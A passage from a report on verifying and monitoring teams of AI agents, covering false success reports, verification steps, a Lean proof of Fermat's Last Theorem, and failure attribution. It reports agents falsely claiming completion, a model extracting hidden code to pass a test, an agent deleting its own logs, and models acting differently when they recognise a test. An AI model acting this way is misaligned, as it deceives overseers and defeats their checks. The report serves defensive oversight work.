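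### What the measured rates count

Operators would most like to know how often agents report success on tasks that failed. Few studies publish this figure, because most benchmarks record whether a task succeeded but not what the agent said about it. The closest figures from the studies in this and earlier sections follow.

| Agents | Counted out of | Result | Why it isn't a rate of false reports |
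|---|---|---|---|
| Single (Owen and Bye) | 2 research write-ups | Both overstated their results | Too few, and all on one problem |
| Single (Xie, Yang and colleagues) | 54 telephone-company tasks with a difficult customer | 65% failed at least once in three attempts | Counts failures, whatever the agent reported |
| Single (Wan and colleagues) | Failed runs, excluding sequences that no model passed | 77% had reached the correct final state | Counts the opposite problem, correct work with a faulty answer |
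| Teams (Cemri and colleagues) | Failures in 1,642 traces | 23.5% were verification problems | Includes missing and faulty checks, not only false reports |
| Teams (Wang and colleagues) | 95 failed runs | 72% contained earlier evidence of the error | Doesn't show what the team finally claimed |

The choice of denominator can change a rate more than a change of model. Suppose an agent reports every success correctly and falsely reports half of its failures as done. Out of 1,000 jobs, the results would be:

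| Jobs that succeed | False reports | Share of all jobs | Share of "done" reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 25 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 800 | 100 | 10% | 11% |
| 500 | 250 | 25% | 33% |

The agent misreports half of its failures in every row, and only the difficulty of the jobs changes. A low rate of false success reports on routine work is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will do on difficult work. A developer can also make an agent's reports more trustworthy by making it fail less often, without changing how it reports.

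Grading faults add to the uncertainty. If the software records ungraded attempts as failures, as in Liu's airline example, an agent's accurate report of success can look false. Liu recommends publishing the share of attempts that each benchmark graded.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model examined the model's internal activity. The judge found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the rate of false success reports in a laboratory test could be lower or higher than the rate in ordinary work.

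An operator can estimate how often agents falsely report success by choosing 100 "done" reports at random and checking each against the state of the environment. If all 100 are true, the rate of false reports is probably below 3%, because at 3% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.97^100). The operator should draw the sample from its own jobs and count routine and difficult ones separately.

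### What newer models and instructions have improved

In the most encouraging result, an instruction recommended in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in the company's tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The instruction tells the model to compare each claim with a tool result from the current session before it reports progress, and to say when something is unverified, when tests have failed and when it has skipped a step. Anthropic gives no figures, so readers can't tell how common such reports were before or how many remained.

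The instruction should help most against invented results and known omissions. It helps less against silent failures, because a false claim can match a misleading tool result. Ash, for example, could have pointed to a message confirming that its mail reset had finished. In a team, the orchestrator's latest tool result may be a subagent's report, and checking a claim against that report only confirms what the subagent said. The instruction for an orchestrator should therefore require a result from the database or service itself.

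Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5.1 that if one part of a job is blocked, it should complete the rest and say exactly what it left out and why. Anthropic also recommends a closing recap that makes sense to someone who reads only the last message. Both recommendations address partial work and suit subagents, because the orchestrator often receives only their last message.

Early stopping has persisted through several releases. Anthropic described it as rare in Fable 5, but its guides for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 still include text that operators can add to prevent it. The 5.2 guide also gives advice on making final reports easier to follow after long tasks. A clear report can still contain false claims, but it helps the owner notice gaps.

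Instructions to keep going also have drawbacks. Anthropic notes that its text for Fable 5.1 can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, so it may finish the wrong task and truthfully report that it is done. An agent told not to stop may also be more likely to declare a blocked job complete. Operators should therefore add the persistence and reporting instructions together and test them on some jobs that the agent can't complete.

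The newest models still can't do some jobs adequately. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, so whether agents accurately report unfinished or inadequate work remains a practical concern.

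## Checking that a task is done

A final report can be wrong even if no agent meant to mislead anyone, so the owner has to test the result. The agent that did the task can say where to look, but the test must read the environment state and not rely on the agent's account of it.

### The five steps of a check

These steps use the mail-order firm's job of replacing old addresses as the example.

1. Write the postconditions before the work starts. "Update the addresses" is too vague to test. "Every customer's address in the live database matches the one the postal service returns today" is either true or false. If the owner waits until there is a result, it is tempting to choose tests that the result will pass.

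2. Have the worker supply evidence with its report, such as the numbers of the records it changed and the database's replies. The evidence tells the verifier where to look, but it doesn't settle the question.

3. Read the environment state by a separate route. The verifier should use its own login and its own query. If the worker's settings file points to a test copy of the database, a verifier that loads the same file will query the test copy too and find the new addresses there.

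4. Test for unwanted side effects. An agent could meet the postcondition above by deleting every customer whose address it couldn't find. The verifier should compare the database with a copy from before the job and list every change that nobody asked for.

5. Accept the work, return it or escalate it. If the worker can fix the problem, the verifier returns the task with the failed postcondition and what it found. If the same postcondition fails twice, or the verifier can't read the state at all, a person should decide. The harness should record "could not check" as a separate outcome, because otherwise it may count as a pass.

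*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) supports deciding on the tests in advance, though its evidence is about single actions rather than whole tasks. In its experiments, a verifier checked each change an agent proposed before the agent made it. The agent completed 8.9 percentage points more tasks when the verifier listed ways the change could be wrong before testing for them than when it came up with them during testing. Looking for ways a change could be wrong, rather than conditions it had to meet to be right, added 5.6 points when the verifier wrote its list before testing, but only 0.1 points when it didn't.

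The agent's most common error in those experiments was failing to make a required change. A verifier that examines only proposed changes can't detect this error, so a team also needs to test the finished state.

### Deleting an email

"Delete this email", the task that Ash failed in the laboratory test, sounds precise, but it doesn't say which copies have to go.

| Copy | How to check it | Can the team remove it? |
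|---|---|---|
| Inbox and other folders on the server | Search every folder through the provider's website | Yes, if it has a tool for deleting mail |
| Trash folder on the server | The same search | Yes, by emptying the folder |
| The agent's own machine, including its memory files | Search the files for the message's text | Yes |
| The sender's and other recipients' mailboxes | Ask those people | No |
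| The provider's backups | Read the provider's policy | No, they expire on the provider's schedule |

The person making the request has to decide which of these copies matter. Shapira wanted to protect a password, so a copy in Ash's memory files would have mattered as much as the one in the inbox.

Before the deletion, the verifier notes the message's ID, a code in the header that is normally unique to each email, and confirms that its search can find the message. Otherwise, an empty search result after the deletion wouldn't show that the message is gone. The verifier also records how many messages the mailbox holds.

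The worker then deletes the message and hands over the server's reply. That reply can mislead, because many mail systems first mark a message for deletion or move it to the trash, and remove it only in a second step. The verifier therefore logs in through the provider's website and repeats its search in every folder, including the trash. To test for side effects, it checks that exactly one of the earlier messages has disappeared and that the agent can still send and receive mail.

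Ash's reset of its mail program would have failed both parts of this check, since the message was still on the server and the mail setup was gone. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so returning the task to it would have achieved little, and the task should have been escalated to Ash's owner. Even after a successful deletion, an accurate report would say that the message is gone from the mailbox but that the sender's copy and any backups remain.

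### What each kind of verifier can establish

| Verifier | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| State query | What a record contains when the query runs | Whether the content is right, or will stay that way |
| Software tests | That a program gives the expected results in the cases tried | How it behaves in other cases |
| Proof checker | That a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Whether the conclusion is the one people wanted |
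| Second agent | Whether a result seems to fit a request in ordinary language | Whether both agents have made the same mistake |
| Person | Whether the result is what they wanted | Whether all 12,000 records are correct |

When a query of the software's state can show whether a task is done, it is usually more reliable than a model's judgment. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two methods on 120 tasks in which agents operated ordinary software. Human reviewers decided whether each task had succeeded. A program that queried the software's state agreed with them on 113 tasks, and a model that read the record of the run agreed on 95. The model often saw only part of what had been on the screen and had to guess the rest.

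The gap was smaller for individual requirements, where the program's judgments matched people's 97.3% of the time and the model's matched 92.2% of the time. But a task succeeds only if it meets all its requirements, so one wrong judgment can reverse the result for the whole task.

A person or agent has to write the queries, and their quality is limited by how well the writer knows the rules. In *Veritas* (2026), an agent wrote the verifiers. On customer-service tasks, their agreement with the correct verdicts was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.47 when the agent did not receive the company rules missing from the task description. On programming tasks, withholding such rules made no difference.

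Software tests are especially useful when a result either works or visibly fails. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, which is a demanding test because Linux contains a huge amount of code that the agents did not write. But passing this test doesn't show that the compiler handles every other program correctly or produces fast programs.

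A second agent can notice problems that nobody thought to list. Anthropic used a separate agent as arbiter in its search for security flaws. Only a human verifier can say what they meant, but people have limited time and may approve a long list without reading it. It makes sense to run the exact checks first, give a second agent the questions that can't be settled with a query, and save the person's time for disputed cases and a small random sample.

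### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

A test can pass because there was nothing to check. Suppose the mail-order firm checks that the team has retried every customer on its list of failed updates. If the agent never wrote any failures to the list, the list is empty and the test passes. Mathematicians would say that the statement "every customer on the list was retried" is vacuously true. An agent in the proof project described below noticed that a statement it was working on might be vacuously true in some cases, because nothing met its conditions.

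A worker can also tailor its result to pass the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The worker should therefore have no access to the verifier's code or the expected results.

The simplest precaution is to make sure that the test can fail. The firm can run the test before the work starts, when it should fail because most of the old addresses are still there. The firm can also put twenty wrong addresses into a copy of the finished database and count how many the test finds.

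The number of faulty runs a judge flags means little without the number of false alarms. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a fairly small model to judge the runs. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. It can't have detected the faults, because it saw the same text as in the correct runs, which it flagged just as often.

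The same model did much better when Mohammadi told it to check each step, flagging every fault of those four types and none of 100 correct runs. A firm that plants errors should therefore also include an equal number of correct records and compare how often the test flags each kind.

Even a sound test can miss the owner's intention. Some of the mail-order firm's customers may have asked for parcels to go to their workplace. An agent that replaces those addresses with the postal service's records meets the postcondition but sends the parcels to the wrong place. More tests of the same postcondition won't reveal the mistake. The firm could instead have someone look at twenty finished records before the agents do the rest, choosing unusual ones such as customers with two addresses or a recent complaint.

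### What a verifier is worth

Suppose a team of agents reports 1,000 tasks as done and 800 of them really are. A verifier passes 95% of the tasks that are done and 20% of those that aren't. It accepts 760 tasks that are done and 40 that aren't, so 95% of the accepted tasks are done, up from 80% of the reported ones. It also rejects 40 tasks that are done.

If *d* is the share of tasks really done, *t* the share of those that the verifier passes and *f* the share of failures that it passes, the share of accepted tasks that are done is

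*dt* / (*dt* + (1 − *d*)*f*).

A second verifier with the same rates checks the 800 accepted tasks. If its errors are independent of the first one's, it passes 722 of the good results and 8 of the failures, so about 99% of the results it passes are good. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 800 and adds nothing. Verifiers with partly correlated errors fall between these two cases.

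Suppose each check costs $1, each rejected task takes $10 worth of a person's time, and each failure the firm accepts costs it $100.

| Checks | Tasks accepted | Share really done | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | $20,000 |
| One verifier | 800 | 95% | $7,000 |
| Two, with independent errors | 730 | 99% | $5,300 |
| Two, where the second passes half of the failures the first missed | 742 | 97% | $6,380 |
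| Two that make the same mistakes | 800 | 95% | $7,800 |

The first verifier saves $13,000, while the second saves at most $1,700 and can increase the total cost. If an accepted failure cost $10 instead of $100, even the independent second verifier would lose money, because its 800 checks and the 70 extra rejections would cost $1,500 and prevent only $320 of damage.

The result also depends on how often the team succeeds. If half of the tasks are really done, 83% of those that the single verifier accepts are done, but this falls to 54% if only a fifth are done. When a firm moves its agents to harder work, a larger share of the tasks it accepts will therefore be failures, even if the verifier is just as good at recognising them.

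These results all require *t* and *f*, which verifiers that produce a score don't supply. *E-valuator* (2025) notes that a firm that rejects everything below some score has no guarantee of how often it will be wrong, and proposes a statistical method for keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. A simpler approach is to run the verifier on 100 tasks known to be done and 100 known to have failed. If it passes 20 of the failed tasks, the true rate at which it passes failures is probably between 13% and 29%, which is precise enough to decide whether to use it.

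### How often model-based judges accept false claims

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false completion reports and then tested whether models could recognise them. The main data came from eight families of models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents failed 1,730 tasks. In 36% of these failures, the agent claimed success in its last message. In 44%, it admitted failure or handed the case over, and the rest were unclear.

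A pattern-matching program assigned these labels from the wording of the last message. People checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. The 36% may still be somewhat too high, because it can include agents that failed their task by giving a refund the airline's rules forbid, then reported that refund confidently and truthfully.

The share was 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telephone company tasks. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. Advani suggests that this independent check discouraged false claims, but one such setting isn't enough to show that it caused the lower share.

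Five models then judged about 300 runs. Some read the whole record, some were given a checklist or told to go through the run step by step, and some saw the correct task specification. Advani measured how often a judge gave a false success a more suspicious score than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65. The judges tended to accept confidently worded claims of success regardless of what had happened in the database.

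The share of false claims accepted by a judge that scores 0.65 depends partly on how many of the finished tasks it passes. If the judge answers only pass or fail and passes 95% of the tasks that are done, it would also pass 65% of the false claims. In the example of 1,000 tasks, it would accept 760 tasks that are done and 130 that aren't. The share of accepted tasks that are done would rise only from 80% to 85%.

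Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, in which agents write code to use simulated apps, and the best judge scored 0.54. That score is weak evidence of how good the judges are, because all 200 runs had failed. A judge that correctly called them all failures would also have scored about 0.5.

Mohammadi's judge found every fault when it checked each step, which seems to contradict these results. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Mohammadi's faults were single wrong steps in a small scripted setting, where a careful reader could find them. The failures in tau2-bench arose naturally, and some may have left no obvious trace in the conversation. Advani's judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may do better.

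A much simpler program outperformed the judges. It learned from labelled runs which words and word pairs are associated with false claims, and scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. With the same number of alarms, it and similar detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. A firm could use such a program to choose which reports to check first, but a report's wording alone can't establish that an order exists.

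In a team of agents, the judge may not see the full record. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana, 2026) tested seven models on the same runs with and without parts of the evidence. Some versions combined several tool calls into one, hid another agent's work or shortened the history. Up to about 31% of correct verdicts were lost after such a change. Judges that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that had to cite evidence or deliberate were more likely to decline to give one. Declining is safer if the harness escalates the case. A verifier should therefore receive the subagents' own traces, or better still access to the database, rather than the orchestrator's summary.

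### What checks add and what they cost

Most experiments add a verifier to one working agent, making a team of two at most, and their results are encouraging. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested a gate that checks every change to stored data before an agent makes it. On simulated airline tasks, with the older GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gate raised the success rate from 50% to 72%. With only checks in ordinary program code, the rate was 68%, and with only questions to a judge model, it was 57%. Each version ran only once, so the difference between 68% and 72% could be chance.

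A judge model built for yes-or-no decisions cost $0.0003 to $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0127 to $0.0231 for commercial language models. These figures exclude the cost of the extra work the agent does after the judge rejects its work.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) used a subagent as a verifier to check each action against the conversation and the company's rules. GPT-5.4 alone passed 46% of tasks in all four attempts, and adding the verifier with a checklist raised this by 12 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker agent, gained 16 points because it broke more rules that the verifier could catch. Using GPT-5.4-mini to verify GPT-5.4's actions cut the cost per attempt by about 13% but halved the gain to 6 points, so it is worthwhile only where mistakes do little harm.

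Using more tokens on verification doesn't necessarily make it better. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared ways of checking practice websites where developers train agents. When one model did the checking, 70% of the resulting tasks could be completed. A coordinated group of verifiers raised this to 87% with nearly the same number of tokens by directing later checks to the defects most likely to follow from earlier ones. Repeatedly asking independent verifiers used the most tokens. The group also coordinated the repairs, so not all of its advantage came from finding more defects.

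### A thousand agents and a proof checker

Formal mathematical proofs offer a much stronger check because every step is written in a language that a computer can check. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 Anthropic agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in one such language, Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2.

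Anthropic had published the first complete formal proof in September 2026. Dozens of agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days, using a platform built for such projects and occasional directions from a researcher. The new team had no researcher directing it and used only general tools. It finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it started with 47 proved results from the first project and a list of 60 statements to prove, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the new team was.

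One lead agent and 999 helpers shared a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. The database could handle many agents writing at once and, for example, keep two from claiming the same task. The agents submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them. An agent could write in the database that it had finished, but its proof still had to pass the grader.

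The safety controls addressed a different risk, that the agents might do something harmful while they worked. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with no internet access, and could reach the model, the database and the repository only through a gateway. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. None of these controls tested whether the mathematics was right.

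When Anthropic ran about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. That is why each of the 1,000 agents had its own machine. In the first attempts at the September proof, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. The platform solved this by recording how the statements depended on each other.

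The agents also wrote some false statements for others to prove. Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but agents could have wasted days trying to write one. So other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone started proving it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false statement that one reviewer approved after arguing that a case held. Another agent calculated the case and found a counterexample. The second review helped because it used a different method instead of rereading the same argument.

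### What the proof checker guaranteed

The September platform marked the theorem "Proved" before the job was quite finished. It had checked each of about 30,000 results separately, assuming that any other results used in the proof were true. Two proofs that each relied on the other's result could therefore both pass, even though the reasoning was circular. The acceptance test was therefore to recompile everything from the source files, match each proof to its statement, look for hidden assumptions and confirm that no result depended on itself, directly or through other results.

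About 25 minutes after the platform marked the theorem as proved, one agent told the people on the project what that status meant, what nobody had checked yet and when to expect the first result. The message is a good model for a completion report because readers could see exactly how far the checking had got. The proof later passed the recheck.

The finished proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms, the basic assumptions on which it builds all other mathematics. Anthropic also used a separate program to confirm that the theorem in the proof matched the statement in Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. This comparison guards against a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. To know that the theorem holds, a reader needs only to understand one short statement and trust the axioms and the checking software, without having to trust the agents or follow 13 million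 lines.

### Why few other tasks have such a checker

The proof project had an exact goal before any agent started work, because mathematicians had already written the theorem in Lean and agree on what it means. Nobody can state "these two records belong to the same person" as precisely, because a database contains only records about people. A checker could confirm that a merge followed the telephone rule, but not that the rule was right.

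A proof also contains everything needed to check it. Lean can check it again tomorrow and get the same answer, whereas a second check of a customer's address may give a different answer because the customer has moved. And a wrong proof does no damage before the checker rejects it. If an agent sends 12,000 letters to the wrong addresses, a verifier can find the mistake but can't undo it. Such actions need a check beforehand, even a weaker one.

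Many ordinary jobs still have parts that a program can test exactly. After merging its customer records, the mail-order firm can check that it has the same number of orders as before, that each order belongs to exactly one customer and that the unpaid balances add up to the same total. These tests would catch lost orders and half-finished merges. They would still pass if the team had merged a mother's record with her adult daughter's, so someone would also have to check a sample of the merged records, starting with those whose first names or dates of birth differ.

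## Monitoring a running team and tracing a failure to its source

A check at the end of a job can show that the job failed, but by then the team has spent money and may have sent letters. A monitor watches the agents while they work and can raise an alarm or stop them. The records it reads also help people find out afterwards where a failure began.

### What to record

The harness should keep one log for the whole team, in order of time, with:

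- every message between agents, including its sender and recipient
- every tool call, with its inputs and result
- every change to a file, database or account, and the agent that made it
- the tokens and money each agent spends
- which agent started which, and on whose behalf
- faults in the harness itself, such as a model provider refusing a request.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own ID. Otherwise, five address agents that run the same model would look like one agent in the log. They also recommend recording how the recipient interprets each message. In their example, a travel request doesn't name a departure airport, and the booking agent assumes the traveller will leave from head office. If the log includes that assumption, an investigator can see why the ticket is wrong.

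The agents must not be able to change the log. In the $78,000 case described earlier, the agent deleted most of its own records.

| Signal | Failure it may point to | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same call keeps returning the same result | A loop | The agent is waiting for a long calculation |
| All agents agree as soon as they see each other's answers | Premature consensus | The question is easy |
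| Answers switch back and forth | A disagreement that nobody has settled | New evidence keeps arriving |
| An agent reports a change that the log doesn't contain | A false completion report | The record was already correct |
| Spending rises but accepted work doesn't | Runaway resource use | The team is on a hard part of the job |
| A file or fact has no recorded source | An invented claim that may spread | A person added it by hand |

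Ordinary code can detect most of these signals. If the address agent reports 12,000 updates and the log contains no changes to the live database, a program can raise an alarm without judging the agent's reasoning. The signals from a debate are harder to interpret because agents may agree because they are right.

### Warnings one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues built models that try to predict three problems in a debate one round before they begin: premature consensus, disagreement that the agents never resolve on its merits, and failure to recover after an agent declines to answer.

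The study used 304 debates in 152 pairs. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, so the question's difficulty could not indicate which debate would fail. A language model that was not given the outcomes marked the round in which each problem began.

The early-warning model is a random forest that combines the predictions of 300 simple decision trees. It uses 40 measurements, such as the size of the majority, the number of agents that changed their answers, whether one agent disagrees with all the others, and how confident the agents say they are. It doesn't read the messages. Pitre and colleagues tested it on each pair after training it on all the others.

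In this table, recall is the share of affected debates that a method caught in time, and precision is the share of its warnings that were right.

| Problem | Warn whenever agents disagree: recall / precision | Model-based judge: recall / precision | Random forest: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 97% / 45% | 46% / 46% | 69% / 60% |
| Unsettled disagreement | 96% / 46% | 33% / 46% | 70% / 52% |
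| No recovery after a missing answer | 98% / 32% | 63% / 72% | 74% / 88% |

The simple rule has high recall because it warns about almost every debate. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read all the messages but could hardly predict premature consensus. Its figures imply that it warned about 46% of the debates that reached premature consensus and about 43% of the others.

The random forest was better, but its usefulness varied by problem. For unsettled disagreement, it classified 58% of debates correctly, compared with 55% for a method that never warns. For missing answers, a rule that warns whenever an agent declines to answer had 92% recall and 74% precision. An operator could add that rule to a harness without training a model.

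### False alarms when failures are rare

The precision figures would be lower for a team that fails less often. In the test, 134 of the 304 debates (44%) had premature consensus. A recall of 69% and a precision of 60% mean that the random forest caught about 92 of these and gave false alarms in about 62 of the other 170 (36%).

The next table applies these rates to 1,000 debates. The 44% comes from the test, and the lower rates are assumptions.

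| Share with premature consensus | Caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 304 | 202 | 60% |
| 20% | 138 | 288 | 32% |
| 5% | 35 | 342 | 9% |
| 1% | 7 | 356 | 2% |

If 5% of debates were affected, which may be realistic for a team that does routine work, a person who spent five minutes on each warning would need about 31 hours to find 35 affected debates. Reviewing the same number of debates at random would find about 19, so the model nearly doubles the number found. The warning about missing answers works better at the same rate, where it would catch 37 affected debates and give about 43 false alarms.

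False alarms matter less if a warning starts an automatic check, such as looking up the evidence for the majority's answer. But if that check uses few enough resources, the harness should run it on every debate, which would also cover the 15 affected debates that the model misses.

Some of the model's apparent mistakes may be labelling mistakes, because when Pitre and colleagues had the debates labelled twice for premature consensus, the two sets of labels agreed on 81% of debates. The researchers tested only the warnings, and did not measure whether acting on them leads to better answers.

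### How far an error travels before it shows

In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error began early. In the median run, the team reused the wrong information at five recorded points between the error's origin and the visible failure. Seventy-two runs ended in a wrong output, and the other 23 produced no answer because the team stalled, ran out of budget or was cut off.

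Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed team runs in which people have marked the responsible agent and step. In those 88, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run. Across all 95, the most common origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had enough information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%).

In 29 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the team made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form. These cases suggest that an alarm should identify the claim in doubt and make the team check that claim before planning again.

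Wang and colleagues also estimated which controls could have caught each error. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed before the work starts | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when there is no progress | 40% |
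| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

A recorded source was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control. Most of these runs involved invented facts, which a harness could have rejected for lacking a source.

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

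These estimates come from reading the traces, and nobody reran the teams with the controls in place. No person checked the labels Claude assigned. A judge would probably prevent fewer failures than the 74% estimate suggests, because it can read the evidence and still miss the error. In Advani's tests, described in the previous section, judges often accepted false claims of success even when they had the full record.

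### Why the last agent is often not the source

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. The error started with that agent, but someone who looked only at the final answer would blame the agent that wrote it.

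Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a successful one if the later steps could change in response. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separate decisive errors from steps that only pass an error on and from mistakes that the team later corrects. For loops, they look instead for the step that started the repetition or kept it going, because agents can repeat a useless action without passing on false information.

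People can reasonably disagree about which step was the source. In 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin at the step that people had marked as decisive. They placed it earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on, and later in 11. At the mail-order firm, the matching agent's telephone rule would be the origin, but the merging agent did the first damage. The firm would want to fix both, by testing rules before use and making merges reversible.

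Sometimes a run fails through no fault of any agent. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from a hand-built team called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute four of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and 21 to other agents, mostly the one that browses the web. A log of harness faults would have prevented these misattributions.

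A failure can also arise from many actions that were each reasonable, and then there is no decisive step to find. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which person is responsible for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on tracing the failure to one agent.

### How well programs can name the agent and step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of runs in which a method identifies the exact step, from agent accuracy, the share in which it identifies the right agent. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent usually acts many times in a run. With five agents and 33 steps, which is typical of the Magentic-One runs, a random guess would pick the right agent 20% of the time and the right step 3% of the time.

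Two methods published in October 2026 improve step accuracy by a few percentage points. Liao and colleagues' method traces information backwards from the visible failure, selects up to four suspicious steps, and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. On the two parts of Who&When, it beat the previous best step accuracy by 3.5 and 4.4 points.

Guo and colleagues' method first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. It then checks whether the receiving agent in each of the most important handovers used the information correctly, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Finally, a model reads the whole trace and these findings and picks one step as the source of the failure. On 1,228 failed runs, the method was 2.2 to 11.1 points more accurate than asking the same model to name the step directly.

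Examining handovers added 2.4 to 3.4 points, while knowing which steps depended on each other did not reliably help by itself. On three of the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues made the comparison, examining 13% to 23% of the handovers worked at least as well as examining all of them. A person can investigate a failure in much the same way, by working back from the wrong output and comparing what each agent received with what it passed on.

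Improvements of a few points don't show how often a named step is right. Wang and colleagues' Claude annotator named exactly the same step as people in 45% of runs. It came within one step in 66% of the shorter runs but only 45% of the longer ones. These figures give a rough idea of the difficulty but aren't true accuracy scores, because the annotator was looking for the origin and people had marked the decisive step. *DCFA* (2026) notes that existing methods tend to do worse on long traces. An operator should therefore treat the named step as a place to start reading the trace.

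Liao and colleagues' method predicts the effect of a correction without rerunning the agents. An operator who has saved the team's state can test the effect directly by running the remaining steps several times with the suspected step corrected and several times with it unchanged. If the team succeeds in eight of ten corrected runs but only one of ten uncorrected ones, the step clearly contributed to the failure. Agents that send emails or make payments should work in a test environment during these reruns.

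Operators can also test an attribution program on failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection whose creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail. Operators could do the same with 20 or 30 of their own runs and count how often the program finds the inserted error. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so operators would still need to confirm a good result on some real failures.

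### Limits of monitoring

Agents can produce decisions faster than people can examine them. Suppose a team asks for 400 approvals a day and a careful decision takes three minutes. That is 20 hours of work, so a single reviewer would have to approve most requests with little or no examination. If only the 10% that are costly or hard to reverse go to the reviewer, the work takes two hours. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and occasionally inserting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Reviewers also need the authority to pause the team when they notice a problem.

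An agent can monitor more material than a person can, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a monitoring agent has the same reliability problems as the agents it supervises. Fixed rules behave predictably but tend to miss new kinds of failure. It makes sense to use rules for known signs of failure and an agent for the rest, and to give that agent information the supervised agents did not have, such as a direct view of the database. Running the monitoring agent on a different model may help, though models from different companies still make many of the same errors.

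If developers reward agents for passing a monitor, training may teach the agents to hide the problems the monitor is meant to detect. Reid and colleagues advise keeping monitors' scores out of any training signal.

A monitor that checks one agent at a time can miss some failures. Suppose ten address agents are each allowed to send 60 requests a minute to a service that can handle 300 in total. If each sends 50, every agent is within its limit, but together they send 500 and overload the service. Reid and colleagues make the general point in their 2025 report that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together.

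Totals would reveal the overload, but other group behaviour is harder to detect. Pricing agents for competing shops might each learn that rivals match every price cut, and stop cutting prices. Customers would pay more even though the agents had never exchanged a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after those sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models, but agents could produce the same pattern. Someone would have to compare price changes across all the sellers to detect it, and no single shop has the data to do that.

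### Who can act

The three cases mentioned earlier differ in what people can see and which agents they can stop. Reid and colleagues' 2026 guide for the Australian government calls these cases tiers.

| Tier | What people can see | Who can stop the agents |
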